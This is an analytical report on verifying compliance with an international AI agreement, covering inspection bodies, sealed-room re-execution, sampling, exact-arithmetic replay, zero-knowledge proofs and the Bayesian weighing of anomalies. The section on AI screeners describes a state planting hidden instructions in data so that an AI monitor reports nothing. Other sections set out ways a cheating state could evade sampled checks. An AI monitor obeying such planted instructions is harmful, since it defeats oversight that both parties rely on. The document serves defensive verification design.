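The alternative is to accept that the procedure establishes what happened only afterward. The test-ban treaty works this way because a nuclear explosion is over before anyone can investigate. Inspectors come to find out whether it took place and who might have been responsible. A late finding can still deter A if A expects to be found out and to lose more than it gained. But a state that has broken the AI agreement has a trained model, which it can copy and keep using. The response to a finding that arrived a month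 later would have to address the model as well as A's conduct.

### Who would sit on the body

The simplest body consists of the parties themselves. In May 1973 the Standing Consultative Commission (1973) adopted regulations that gave it an American and a Soviet half, each under its own commissioner. The commissioners took turns in the chair, and each side paid its own costs. Either side could bring experts, and the commission could set up working groups, but its proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. It had no neutral member to settle disagreements between the two halves about the facts.

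The Council in the MIRI draft would have much the same weakness. It initially consists of the United States and China, and it takes active decisions by consensus. If those two countries were States A and B, A could probably stop the Council from sending the technical body to examine A's own logs. The procedure would therefore be weakest in a dispute between the two, which is the dispute that matters most. It would work far better against a third country, which would have no vote or veto. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of who has power over AI, and it may well be the only one the two governments would sign.

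Larger treaties deal with this by barring the disputing states from voting. In the test-ban treaty's council, the two states may join the debate about an inspection but may not vote on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both states from its council's vote on whether to stop an inspection. These rules need a council with plenty of other members, because a council made up of only the two disputing states would have no one left to vote.

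A permanent technical secretariat could establish the facts and leave political decisions to the governments. War on the Rocks proposes one that the United States and China would run jointly. It would receive a narrow set of authenticated records about chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if something looked wrong. Baker and colleagues point to a similar division of labour in nuclear verification, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons but mostly leaves enforcement to states.

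Such a secretariat would have to exist before the first dispute. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for use on AI. Detailed hardware inventories are a sound idea, but the paper rates their feasibility low because no central body has the power to demand them. If A and B began to recruit staff only after the 40 logs had failed, they would argue about every appointment with that case in mind.

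An arbitral panel would suit questions about what the agreement means, such as whether a training job that crashed and restarted counts as one run or two. Typically each side names one member, and those two choose a chair, whose vote decides the matter when they disagree. A panel would be less useful for finding out why a log had changed, and a great power may refuse to give an outsider the deciding vote on its security. None of the clarification procedures described above includes such a panel, although Scher and colleagues mention the International Court of Justice as a place to refer cases.

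Experts whom both sides have approved seem the most promising choice for the technical question. The MIRI draft requires both the inspected state and the requesting state to accept challenge inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of approved people. Analysts for disputed logs could come from the same lists. Both governments would have to approve the names in advance, because otherwise A could reject every competent candidate as soon as it had something to hide.

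### What states have chosen in the past

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who has carried out inspections under arms control treaties. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, drawn from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In the most common model, the parties inspect each other. For example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Other treaties create an organisation with its own inspectors or use an existing organisation's inspectors.

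In bilateral treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 95% of the mechanisms, and institutions did it in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, the share for institutions was 47.4%. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors argue that large groups of states cannot easily coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. All ten clauses that forbade interference with national technical means were in bilateral treaties.

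These figures are based on few cases. If each of the 99 mechanisms counts once, the percentages correspond to 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. A single treaty can contain several mechanisms, so the cases are not independent. The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the papers that introduce the database as forthcoming or under review.

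The sample also leaves out agreements that states never verified. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) counts 128 arms control agreements between 1817 and 2021 and reports that about 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Most importantly, the data record which inspectors states chose but not whose findings the other side believed.

Two teams at the sprint drew different advice from the same database. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty and consider bilateral exchanges insufficient. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also found that the type of inspector depends mainly on whether an agreement is bilateral or multilateral. But for the near term it recommends giving priority to bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments, while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Neither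 proposal quite fits States A and B, which have to check each other. The record favours mutual inspection, if only because the parties to bilateral treaties have almost always done the inspecting themselves. Hardly any pair of states has tried a neutral body, so the record gives no reason to think that one would fail between A and B.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. In their reading of the history, states have not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. The idea is attractive, but A's chips alone would fail about 430 times a quarter, so a sensitive trigger would go off constantly. It might work better one step below inspection, where a failed check would automatically send A a query and require it to preserve the data.

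### Neutrality between the two leading AI powers

A neutral body for AI would draw on a small pool of experts, most of whom work for one side or the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. They started from the contributor lists of three well-known American models and three Chinese ones, 2,708 names in total. Anyone who understands a frontier training run well enough to recognise a disguised one has probably worked for a company in one of the two countries, and may hope to work there again.

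The body would also find it hard to avoid relying on its members' hardware. To repeat A's computation exactly, its analysts may need the same chips as A, and they would have to buy them from a company that one of the governments might be able to influence.

Neutrality would therefore have to come more from the procedure than from the people. The tap in the previous section doesn't have to come from a trusted manufacturer because each state can check the other's equipment, and a body could follow the same principle. Both governments would agree on the tests before any dispute. Each would have an expert in the room and could repeat every step on equipment it chose. The governments would then have little reason to dispute the comparison of the 40 logs with the hashes. The experts would still have to judge whether a fault or a person had changed the logs, so the choice of experts would matter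 for that judgment.

A must also be willing to hand its data to the body, but the MIRI draft gives it a strong reason not to, because the technical body has to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This makes it hard for the body to favour one of them, but A's explanation of a fault would go straight to its main rival. War on the Rocks argues for nearly the opposite, that the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. It warns that AI tools may later extract secrets from stored records that look harmless today. An agreement could reconcile the two aims by letting experts from both sides see the raw data in a sealed room and sending only their findings to the governments. War on the Rocks admits that it is still conjecture whether such filtering can withstand a determined state.

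Pay is another obstacle. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and at the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years, so it already loses expertise. If the AI body matched industry salaries, 50 such engineers would cost between $25 million and $150 million a year. Two large states could afford these salaries, since the chips in State A's data centre alone would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices.

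They would have more trouble finding 50 people whom both security services would clear. But the body may not need that many frontier researchers. Much of the work on a disputed record concerns cables, disks, hashes and access logs. Network and security engineers from third countries could do most of that work.

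## What automated analysis can establish without a visit

State B can learn a good deal about the disputed quarter without sending anyone into State A's data centre. B holds hashes of A's data, so the task is to check the data against the hashes without showing it to B. This works only if both states installed and inspected the equipment before the dispute and have guarded it since.

### From a random draw to a verdict

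Cankaya sets out the procedure in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The sealed room at A's site would contain three small computer clusters. A trusts one cluster, B trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. The clusters share as few parts and as little software as possible, and no ordinary network connects the room to the outside. Three server racks might be enough, because the room handles only a small sample of A's records and no customers are waiting for the results.

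A check would go like this:

1. B picks some of its stored hashes at random and sends the selection into the room over a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. A supplies the data behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and the settings of the original computation, such as the model version and the type of chip.
3. Each cluster hashes the data again, compares the result with the stored hash, and reassembles the network packets into prompts, answers or files.
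4. Each cluster re-executes the computation and compares its result with the recorded one.
5. Each cluster screens the work against the rules, for instance by asking whether it was training or inference and whether the model was an approved one.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short message in a fixed format leaves the room, and both states receive the same copy. When nothing is wrong, it can simply list the hashes that B asked about.

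Re-execution needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for either state to inspect fully. Cankaya would therefore use a much simpler computer to control them. This computer gives the chips the recorded inputs but not the recorded answer. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where a system called CIVET analysed radiation measurements from warheads and showed inspectors only a yes-or-no result. The AI version would be harder to secure because it would have to run large, changing programs.

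B must make its selection after A has committed to the data, and A must not be able to predict it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measured how quickly a provider could exploit a predictable selection. In the paper's system, a provider commits to the intermediate results of a computation, and a formula then selects the parts to check. If the formula depends only on the provider's own commitments, a dishonest provider can fabricate a part, see whether the formula selects it and, if so, try again with slightly different data. With GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, which allows nearly 290,000 attempts an hour. A would also have to answer every request, because if it could decline without penalty, it would decline those that would expose it.

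### Three ways a check can stop early

A fails the check outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match the hash. This is the problem with the 40 disputed logs. Such a failure is the firmest of the possible results, because it rests on a simple calculation that anyone with the data and the hash can repeat. It shows that A cannot back up its commitment, but not what the missing data contained.

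The data may match its hash even though re-running the computation gives a different result. Cankaya's draft lists three explanations: the settings A reported were wrong, something malfunctioned, or the work was not what A had claimed. The first is fairly easy to test. The correct settings should reproduce a genuine result, but almost certainly no settings would reproduce a fabricated one. If A cannot find settings that work, B has good grounds for suspicion but still does not know what the chips were doing.

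The clusters may also disagree with each other, in which case no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. A disagreement means that at least one cluster is faulty or compromised, but it is not evidence of whether A broke the agreement. The stop can also leak information. B could program its cluster to disagree whenever a prompt mentioned a certain weapon, and could then infer from an unexplained stop that a prompt may have mentioned it. The two states would have to agree on how many unexplained stops they will tolerate.

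A match on every cluster shows only that the declared inputs produce the recorded output. Lim and Yong similarly note that their own proofs are not evidence that an earlier computation took place on the provider's usual system. A hidden training run would not appear among the declared computations, so B would have to detect it by finding chip time that A could not adequately explain.

### How many records to draw

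Suppose that A hid the fastest run considered so far, which used all 10,000 chips for 28 hours. A quarter of 90 days has 2,160 hours, so the run filled about 1.3% of it. B divides the record into equal slices and draws some of them at random. If a share f of the slices is bad, each draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − f. All n draws miss them with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one bad slice is:

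1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1.3%, B needs about 230 slices for a 95% chance.

| Share of bad slices | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (the same run in 16-bit arithmetic) | 22 | 92 | 141 |
| 1.3% (the 28-hour run) | 54 | 230 | 353 |
| 0.65% (the 28-hour run, if B recognises only half the bad slices) | 107 | 461 | 709 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

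The formula does not include the total number of slices, and it is accurate as long as B draws only a small fraction of them. Small slices therefore save B a lot of work. If each slice covers 250 chips for one minute, 230 slices contain about 960 chip-hours of work, which 16 chips could repeat in two and a half days. If each slice covered the whole data centre for an hour, 230 slices would contain over a tenth of the quarter's work. Small slices also stop A from gaining much by spreading the run over 320 chips and 36 days, because the run would still take up roughly the same share of the chip time.

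Sampling is much worse at finding a single bad record. Lim and Yong split one answer from Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, into 163 parts. They always proved the first and last parts and drew three of the other 161 at random. A single false part among those 161 would have a 1.9% chance of being drawn, and it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach a 95% chance of selecting it. B can tolerate this weakness when looking for a training run, because a run above the ban's threshold must use a lot of chip time. The weakness would matter far more if the forbidden act were a single request to a model.

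The calculation assumes that the record contains every slice and that the clusters detect a bad slice when B draws one. The taps are meant to ensure the first. The second is less certain because the taps miss the traffic between chips. A slice of the hidden run would not look like training, and A could label it as something else.

If A labels the slice as inference, it must also supply answers. A small model could write them, but re-execution with the declared model would expose the substitution. A could also have computed real answers earlier and held them back, if its chips had spare time then. If A says the chips were idle or awaiting repair, the clusters have nothing to re-execute.

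Cankaya proposes to deal with this through resource accounting, in which the clusters would calculate how heavily the declared jobs must have loaded the chips and compare that with the chips' capacity. He mentions work on this method that had not yet been published. The method would probably expose a data centre that went quiet for 28 hours, but a record listing two server groups as broken for 36 days would be harder to dismiss. Drawing more such slices would not help if B could never recognise one.

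### When honest computers disagree

AI chips usually store numbers with only a few significant digits and round as they add. This is called floating-point arithmetic, and it means the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

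An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. Different orders can give slightly different results because of rounding. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and from there the answers diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt through one large model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely token.

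Karvonen and his co-authors developed a check that tolerates these differences. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If A records the seed, the clusters can repeat the same random choices. The clusters feed the whole recorded answer through the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it again. For each token, they measure how far the recorded choice scored below the one they would have made. They then average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with a limit based on honest runs.

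In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers set the limit so that it would wrongly flag 1% of honest batches. About 300 tokens were then enough to distinguish the original model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. Milder compression, applied to the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. One of the three models varied so much between two types of chip that the standard test missed the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher setting for randomness. The test caught them when both sides used the same chips and software.

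If each of B's 230 checks in a quarter had a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest A would trigger 2.3 false alarms on average and would have a 90% chance of triggering at least one. The hidden run would add about three real alarms, so B would expect about five alarms from a cheating A. An honest A would also trigger five or more in about one quarter in twelve. The alarms alone could therefore not settle the dispute, and B would need to repeat the flagged checks with more data or on matching hardware.

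The better solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference software on Nvidia chips usually gives bit-for-bit identical results under the same conditions. A would have to record the chip type, the exact model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it adds one number per pass through the model.

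The exceptions came from programs in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced the exceptions to particular routines for some compressed models, and a different routine fixed the problem in the case he examined.

Cankaya also built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the chips' rounding. For one part of a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared. The room might therefore not need the same Nvidia chips as A, though imitation is slower.

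With exact results, differences in rounding can be evidence of hidden requests. If A added such requests to a batch, the true batch size would differ from the recorded one, which would often change the last digits of the results. But for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer made a difference in the phase in which the model reads the prompt.

Checking only a sample of the records takes little computation. Cankaya calculates that re-executing 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. At the speed assumed for State A's chips, one H100-equivalent could do that in under three hours. If 0.1% of the records were misreported, the sample would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

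### Training is harder to repeat

Cankaya's results cover only inference on Nvidia chips. Training involves extra calculations in which the order of additions is more likely to vary. Some software fixes this order, and Cankaya notes that developers of leading models already prefer it because it makes training more stable.

A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that exact re-execution would force A to freeze all its software or keep revalidating it, since one unpredictable component could break the re-execution. Cankaya replied that most inference software is already repeatable. The commenter conceded this for inference but still considered training harder, which seems right. A training run also builds on its own earlier results, so the clusters need a saved copy of the model to start from.

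Inspectors can check part of a training run by replaying it between two saved copies of the model. In the schemes Ansari describes, the developer regularly saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a list of the data used. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to the whole sequence of saved copies, and a committee replays randomly chosen intervals, accepting small differences within a limit set by experiment. The scheme is meant for commercial contracts in which the developer is paid only if every sampled interval passes.

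If the parties were states, A would have more reason to try to defeat the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an unsolved problem. A tolerance wide enough to allow for normal variation in chips' results might also let a carefully disguised change pass.

### A referee who repeats only one step

Suppose that A's cluster and B's cluster both replay a declared training run and end up with different models. A referee could repeat the whole run, but would need a powerful computer that both states trusted. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called refereed delegation that needs only a weak trusted computer. If the two clusters start from the same point and end with different results, there must be a first step where their computations differ. The referee only has to find that step and repeat part of it.

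For a run of 8,000 training steps, the search could go as follows:

1. Each cluster sends the referee a hash of its model after every 400 steps. The hashes match at step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. The clusters repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps, then do the same for the critical 20 steps with a hash after each one. The referee finds that they first differ at step 5,013.
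3. Each cluster lists the operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
4. If the clusters disagree about which operation belongs there or which data went into it, the referee checks the agreed program and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation.

The clusters repeat about 5% of the run during the search. The referee may need only dozens of megabytes of memory for the final operation, although a saved copy of the model can take up many gigabytes. Either the third party's cluster or a modest computer belonging to the neutral body could do this job.

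The method identifies the wrong result as long as at least one side is honest. This assumption is fairly safe between rivals, since B has no reason to confirm a false result from A. But two clusters with the same hidden flaw would agree on the wrong answer, and the referee would never learn of the error.

The method also depends on exact arithmetic. Arun and his co-authors wrote software that fixes the order of additions on different chips. With this software, a model with one billion parameters took 58% longer for inference and 67% longer for training on an Nvidia A100. With eight billion parameters, inference took about twice as long. They tested the software only on single chips with 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs use thousands of chips and less precise numbers. The referee decides only whose replay is correct, so it doesn't help B with a run that A never declared.

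### Proof without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. It would let A convince B that a recorded answer came from a particular model and prompt without B's equipment handling the model or the prompt.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check that Y = WX, a verifier can choose a random row of numbers, r, and compare rY with (rW)X. This only requires multiplying rows by matrices, which takes far less computation than multiplying two matrices. In suitable arithmetic, a wrong Y has almost no chance of passing.

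This test requires access to W and X. A zero-knowledge proof allows a similar check while keeping the numbers hidden. A commits to the model and all the intermediate results, receives random challenges, and gives answers that are consistent only if the calculation was correct. Many systems use sumcheck, which checks a claim about a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

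Producing the proof takes far more computation than the original task, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). In early 2025, Arun and his co-authors put the difference at a factor of 10,000 or more.

By November 2026, proving inference had become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof for a model with 32 billion parameters that took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. At that speed, proofs for 230 sampled texts would take about six hours, so computing time alone need no longer rule them out.

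Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now they suit models whose weights are public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, but each proof normally checks only the last token of a passage.

The proof also applies to a slightly different model. Solberg's system uses whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic, and its most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The taps in A's data centre would have recorded the original model's answers, so the proof would match the hashes only if A had used the whole-number version to serve its customers. A proof could instead reproduce the chips' rounding, but this is an open problem, according to Cankaya's draft.

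Proving a whole training run still takes far too long. Xia and her co-authors cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, a light form of further training, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy all of A's chips for about eight years. This estimate is rough because nobody has proved a run of that size.

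A state could also accept a faster proof that reveals more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for checking. An established zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds for the same seven-billion-parameter model. The faster proof discloses some of the model's weights and intermediate values, which A is unlikely to want to send to B, but it might be acceptable inside the sealed room.

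### AI systems that read the confidential data

Re-execution can show which computation produced a result, but deciding whether the agreement allowed it may take judgement. If the agreement bans certain uses of AI, checking compliance requires reading the prompts and answers. In Cankaya's draft, the system would screen millions of jobs a day, far too many for human inspectors, and A would not want B's officials to read them. An AI system in the sealed room could read the prompts and answers and release only a verdict.

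The draft describes an early inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude. It distinguished training from inference using measurements such as power and memory use. In State A's case, that distinction matters most, but the taps do not supply those measurements. The draft also describes another early design, Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may reply only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error", which limits what it can leak.

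A wrote or handled much of the material that the screener would read, so A could hide instructions in it for the screener to report nothing. False alarms are another weakness. If a screener wrongly flagged one job in a thousand, a million jobs a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms. A commenter on the draft argued that a cheat could hide among these until the other side learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya had described the same danger for technical faults in general. Nobody has yet shown how large the danger would be in practice.

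Screeners are also hard to use in a system of clusters that must agree. If A and B use different AI models, legitimate differences between the models' assessments will repeatedly stop the check, but if they use the same model, a single trick could fool both screeners. A and B could use the screeners to choose which records to examine more closely, and base the verdict on hashes and re-execution. Either way, B would have an advantage because it could later rescreen old records with better software, and A cannot know today what that software will detect.

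### One room at each site or a shared data centre

The jointly verified data centre proposed in the 2025 Oxford report would do the work of many sealed rooms in one place. The states would have fewer buildings to guard and could afford more computing power and closer inspection of the equipment.

They would need that computing power mainly to check training. Replaying 1% of a training run at the ban's threshold takes 10^22 operations, or 18 days on 16 chips. Three racks are enough to check sampled answers but would be slow for checking training.

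However, the data would have to leave A's site. Cankaya's draft favours keeping even encrypted data inside the monitored building, because a leak of a few bits from the analysis computers could matter. A shared centre would hold secrets from every site, which would make it an obvious target for spies. The parties would also have to agree on which country would host it.

According to Baker and colleagues, even small clusters that both sides can secure still have to be built. It would be sensible to start with a room at each site for checking inference, and to build a shared centre only if the agreement requires regular replays of training.

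### What the room could report about State A

For the 40 disputed logs, the room could check records from the same server groups just before and after the gap, and rerun any work A had declared for those hours. If everything around the gap reproduced exactly, less chip time would remain unexplained, perhaps less than a banned run needs.

| Question | Can remote analysis answer it? | What the answer depends on |
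|---|---|---|
| Does the data match the hash that A handed over? | It can settle this | A has to produce the data |
| Would the declared model and settings give the recorded answer? | It can settle this for many inference systems on Nvidia chips | A must have recorded the settings and batch sizes, and the software must add in a repeatable order |
| Which of two conflicting replays is correct? | It can settle this in small tests | Refereed delegation needs exact arithmetic, so far shown only on single chips |
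| Did a hidden run take up at least 1.3% of the recorded chip time? | It can narrow this | 230 slices give a 95% chance of drawing a bad one, which the clusters must then recognise |
| Did A carry out a declared training run as described? | It can narrow this | Replays cover only sampled intervals and may have to allow small differences |
| Did anyone use a model for a forbidden purpose? | It can narrow this | AI screeners may raise false alarms or fall for hidden instructions |
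| Did a fault or a person alter the 40 logs? | It cannot reach this from the hashes alone | Investigators need other evidence, such as repair records and access logs |
| Did data leave through a cable without a tap? | It cannot reach this | Someone has to examine the building |
| Does A have chips that it never declared? | It cannot reach this | Undeclared chips leave nothing in the record to sample |

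## How an anomaly becomes a finding of violation

The checks in the sealed room have shown that 40 of State A's logs do not match the hashes that State B holds. A has little room to deny it, but B wants to know whether A trained a banned model, and the mismatch alone cannot answer that. There are four steps from a failed check to a formal decision:

| Step | Question | The 40 logs |
|---|---|---|
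| Anomaly | Did a check give an unexpected result? | The logs fail to match their hashes |
| Technical finding | What does the evidence show once experts have repeated the check? | A cannot produce the data it committed to |
| Attribution | Did a fault or a person cause this, and what was the person trying to do? | A disk failed, or someone erased the traces of a run |
| Determination | Did A break the agreement? | A did or did not train a model above 10^24 FLOP |

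Attributing an anomaly to a deliberate act or a mistake does not settle whether A violated the agreement. An engineer might have altered the logs on purpose to hide an embarrassing crash, even though no banned run took place. A might also miscount its operations and exceed the limit by accident, which would still break the agreement.

### Who takes each step

In earlier treaties, technical staff usually report facts and governments decide what they mean. The nuclear test-ban treaty leaves more to governments than most. Its international data centre processes signals and estimates where they came from, but each government judges with its own experts whether the source was an earthquake or an explosion (Richards and Kim, 1997, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*).

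The IAEA's inspectors report a state's non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The Board decides whether the state has broken its obligations and reports violations to the UN Security Council.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report their factual findings after a challenge inspection and describe how much access the state allowed. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred. In Syria, one mission established whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and in 2018 the member states decided to set up separate arrangements for identifying the users.

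If A were one of the two leading powers, the MIRI draft's consensus rule would let it block a determination against itself. The technical finding might then be the last step both states accept. B would have to decide from that finding whether A had violated the agreement, as governments do under the test-ban treaty.

### What one anomaly is worth

An anomaly is a check that fails and then fails again when repeated. It is stronger evidence of cheating if honest states rarely produce the same anomaly. Suppose state A breaks the agreement in 1% of quarters, and an anomaly occurs in 90% of quarters with a violation and 5% of quarters without one. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

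In 10,000 such quarters, A would cheat in 100 and comply in 9,900. The cheating would produce 90 quarters with an anomaly, and honest faults would produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 quarters with an anomaly would therefore involve a violation, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.154

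The probability that A is guilty after an anomaly depends partly on how common violations are. They are rare in the example, so the 5% chance of an anomaly if A is honest does not imply a 95% probability that A is guilty.

Suppose a second, independent check of a different kind, with the same error rates, also finds an anomaly. Both checks would flag 81 of the 90 violations and about 25 of the 495 honest quarters, so the chance of a violation rises to about 77%. A third independent anomaly would raise it to 98%.

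These results also depend on the initial 1%, which is a political judgement. If B thought that A cheated in 10% of quarters, two anomalies would make it 97% sure. A third country that started from 0.1% would reach only 24%. Governments that start from different probabilities could still agree that an anomaly is 18 times as likely in a quarter with a violation as in an honest one (90% divided by 5%), so it would make sense for the experts to report this ratio and for the governments to supply the starting probability.

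### Two anomalies with one cause

The rise from 15% to 77% assumes that honest faults affect the two checks independently, but a single fault could trigger both. Suppose a network tap drops packets. Its hashes then cover incomplete traffic, so A's intact logs fail to match them. The tap also records fewer answers than the chips produced, which makes it look to B as if some chips were doing undeclared work.

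Suppose that a faulty tap always produces both anomalies, while other honest faults produce the second one only 5% of the time. The result then depends on how many of the 495 honest anomalies come from the tap:

| Share of honest anomalies caused by the tap | Chance of a violation after both anomalies |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 24% |
| All | 14% |

If the faulty tap causes all the anomalies that occur when A is complying, a second anomaly is no evidence against A. The chance that A is cheating falls slightly, from 15% to 14%, because the faulty tap always produces a second anomaly, while cheating does so only 90% of the time.

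Before counting two anomalies as two pieces of evidence, the experts should check whether both depend on the same device, program or member of staff. Replacing the tap and repeating the test would help with future traffic. For past traffic, the experts can check whether A complained at the time, because A recomputes every hash and should have noticed a faulty tap at once. If A complained only after B's query, the complaint deserves less weight.

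### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If B must prove that a hidden run took place, A benefits from every gap in the record. If the burden is on A, it must prove that no hidden run took place, which may be impossible even for an honest state.

International practice offers two models. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and Britain could not collect evidence inside Albania. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof, but it allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as that evidence left no reasonable doubt. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement is stricter towards the inspected state, because the agency's Board may report a state when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear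 material has gone missing from civilian use, even without proof that any has.

An AI agreement could combine the two. A would have to account for its declared chips, because it owns them and keeps the records, while B would have to show that the unexplained chip time contained a banned run. Failing to account for chips would be a less serious charge than illegal training, but much easier to prove.

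The standard of proof, meaning the degree of certainty a decision requires, should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a false accusation does F units of harm and a missed violation does M, accusing A does less expected harm than not accusing it once the probability of a violation exceeds F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and two independent anomalies would suffice. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90% and B would need a third anomaly. Asking A for more records does little harm if A is innocent, so B could do that on a much lower standard of proof.

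**Failure to produce data should count against A if A had a duty to keep the data and could easily have done so.** Otherwise, deleting records would be the best way to hide a run. At the prices used earlier, drives for a spare copy of the quarter's output would cost about €550,000, so A could easily keep one. A could plausibly lose one copy by accident, but losing both would be suspicious.

No such inference is fair if B's own equipment failed or if B had blocked the exchange of data.

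### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. During the 1980s, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding this limit, though the Soviet Union had probably respected it. The United States monitored Soviet tests from abroad by converting the magnitude of their seismic waves into an explosive yield.

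The formula for this conversion came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. An early warning came in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

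Small errors in magnitude matter a great deal because the scale is logarithmic. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives this relationship for the Kazakh site:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.20. Adding just 0.24 to the magnitude doubles the estimated yield to 300 kilotons.

When the two countries began observing the treaty in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above the limit. President Carter's administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. If the full correction would have halved an estimate, for example, the half correction would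 divide it by only about 1.4, so a legal explosion of 150 kilotons would still look like one of about 212 kilotons.

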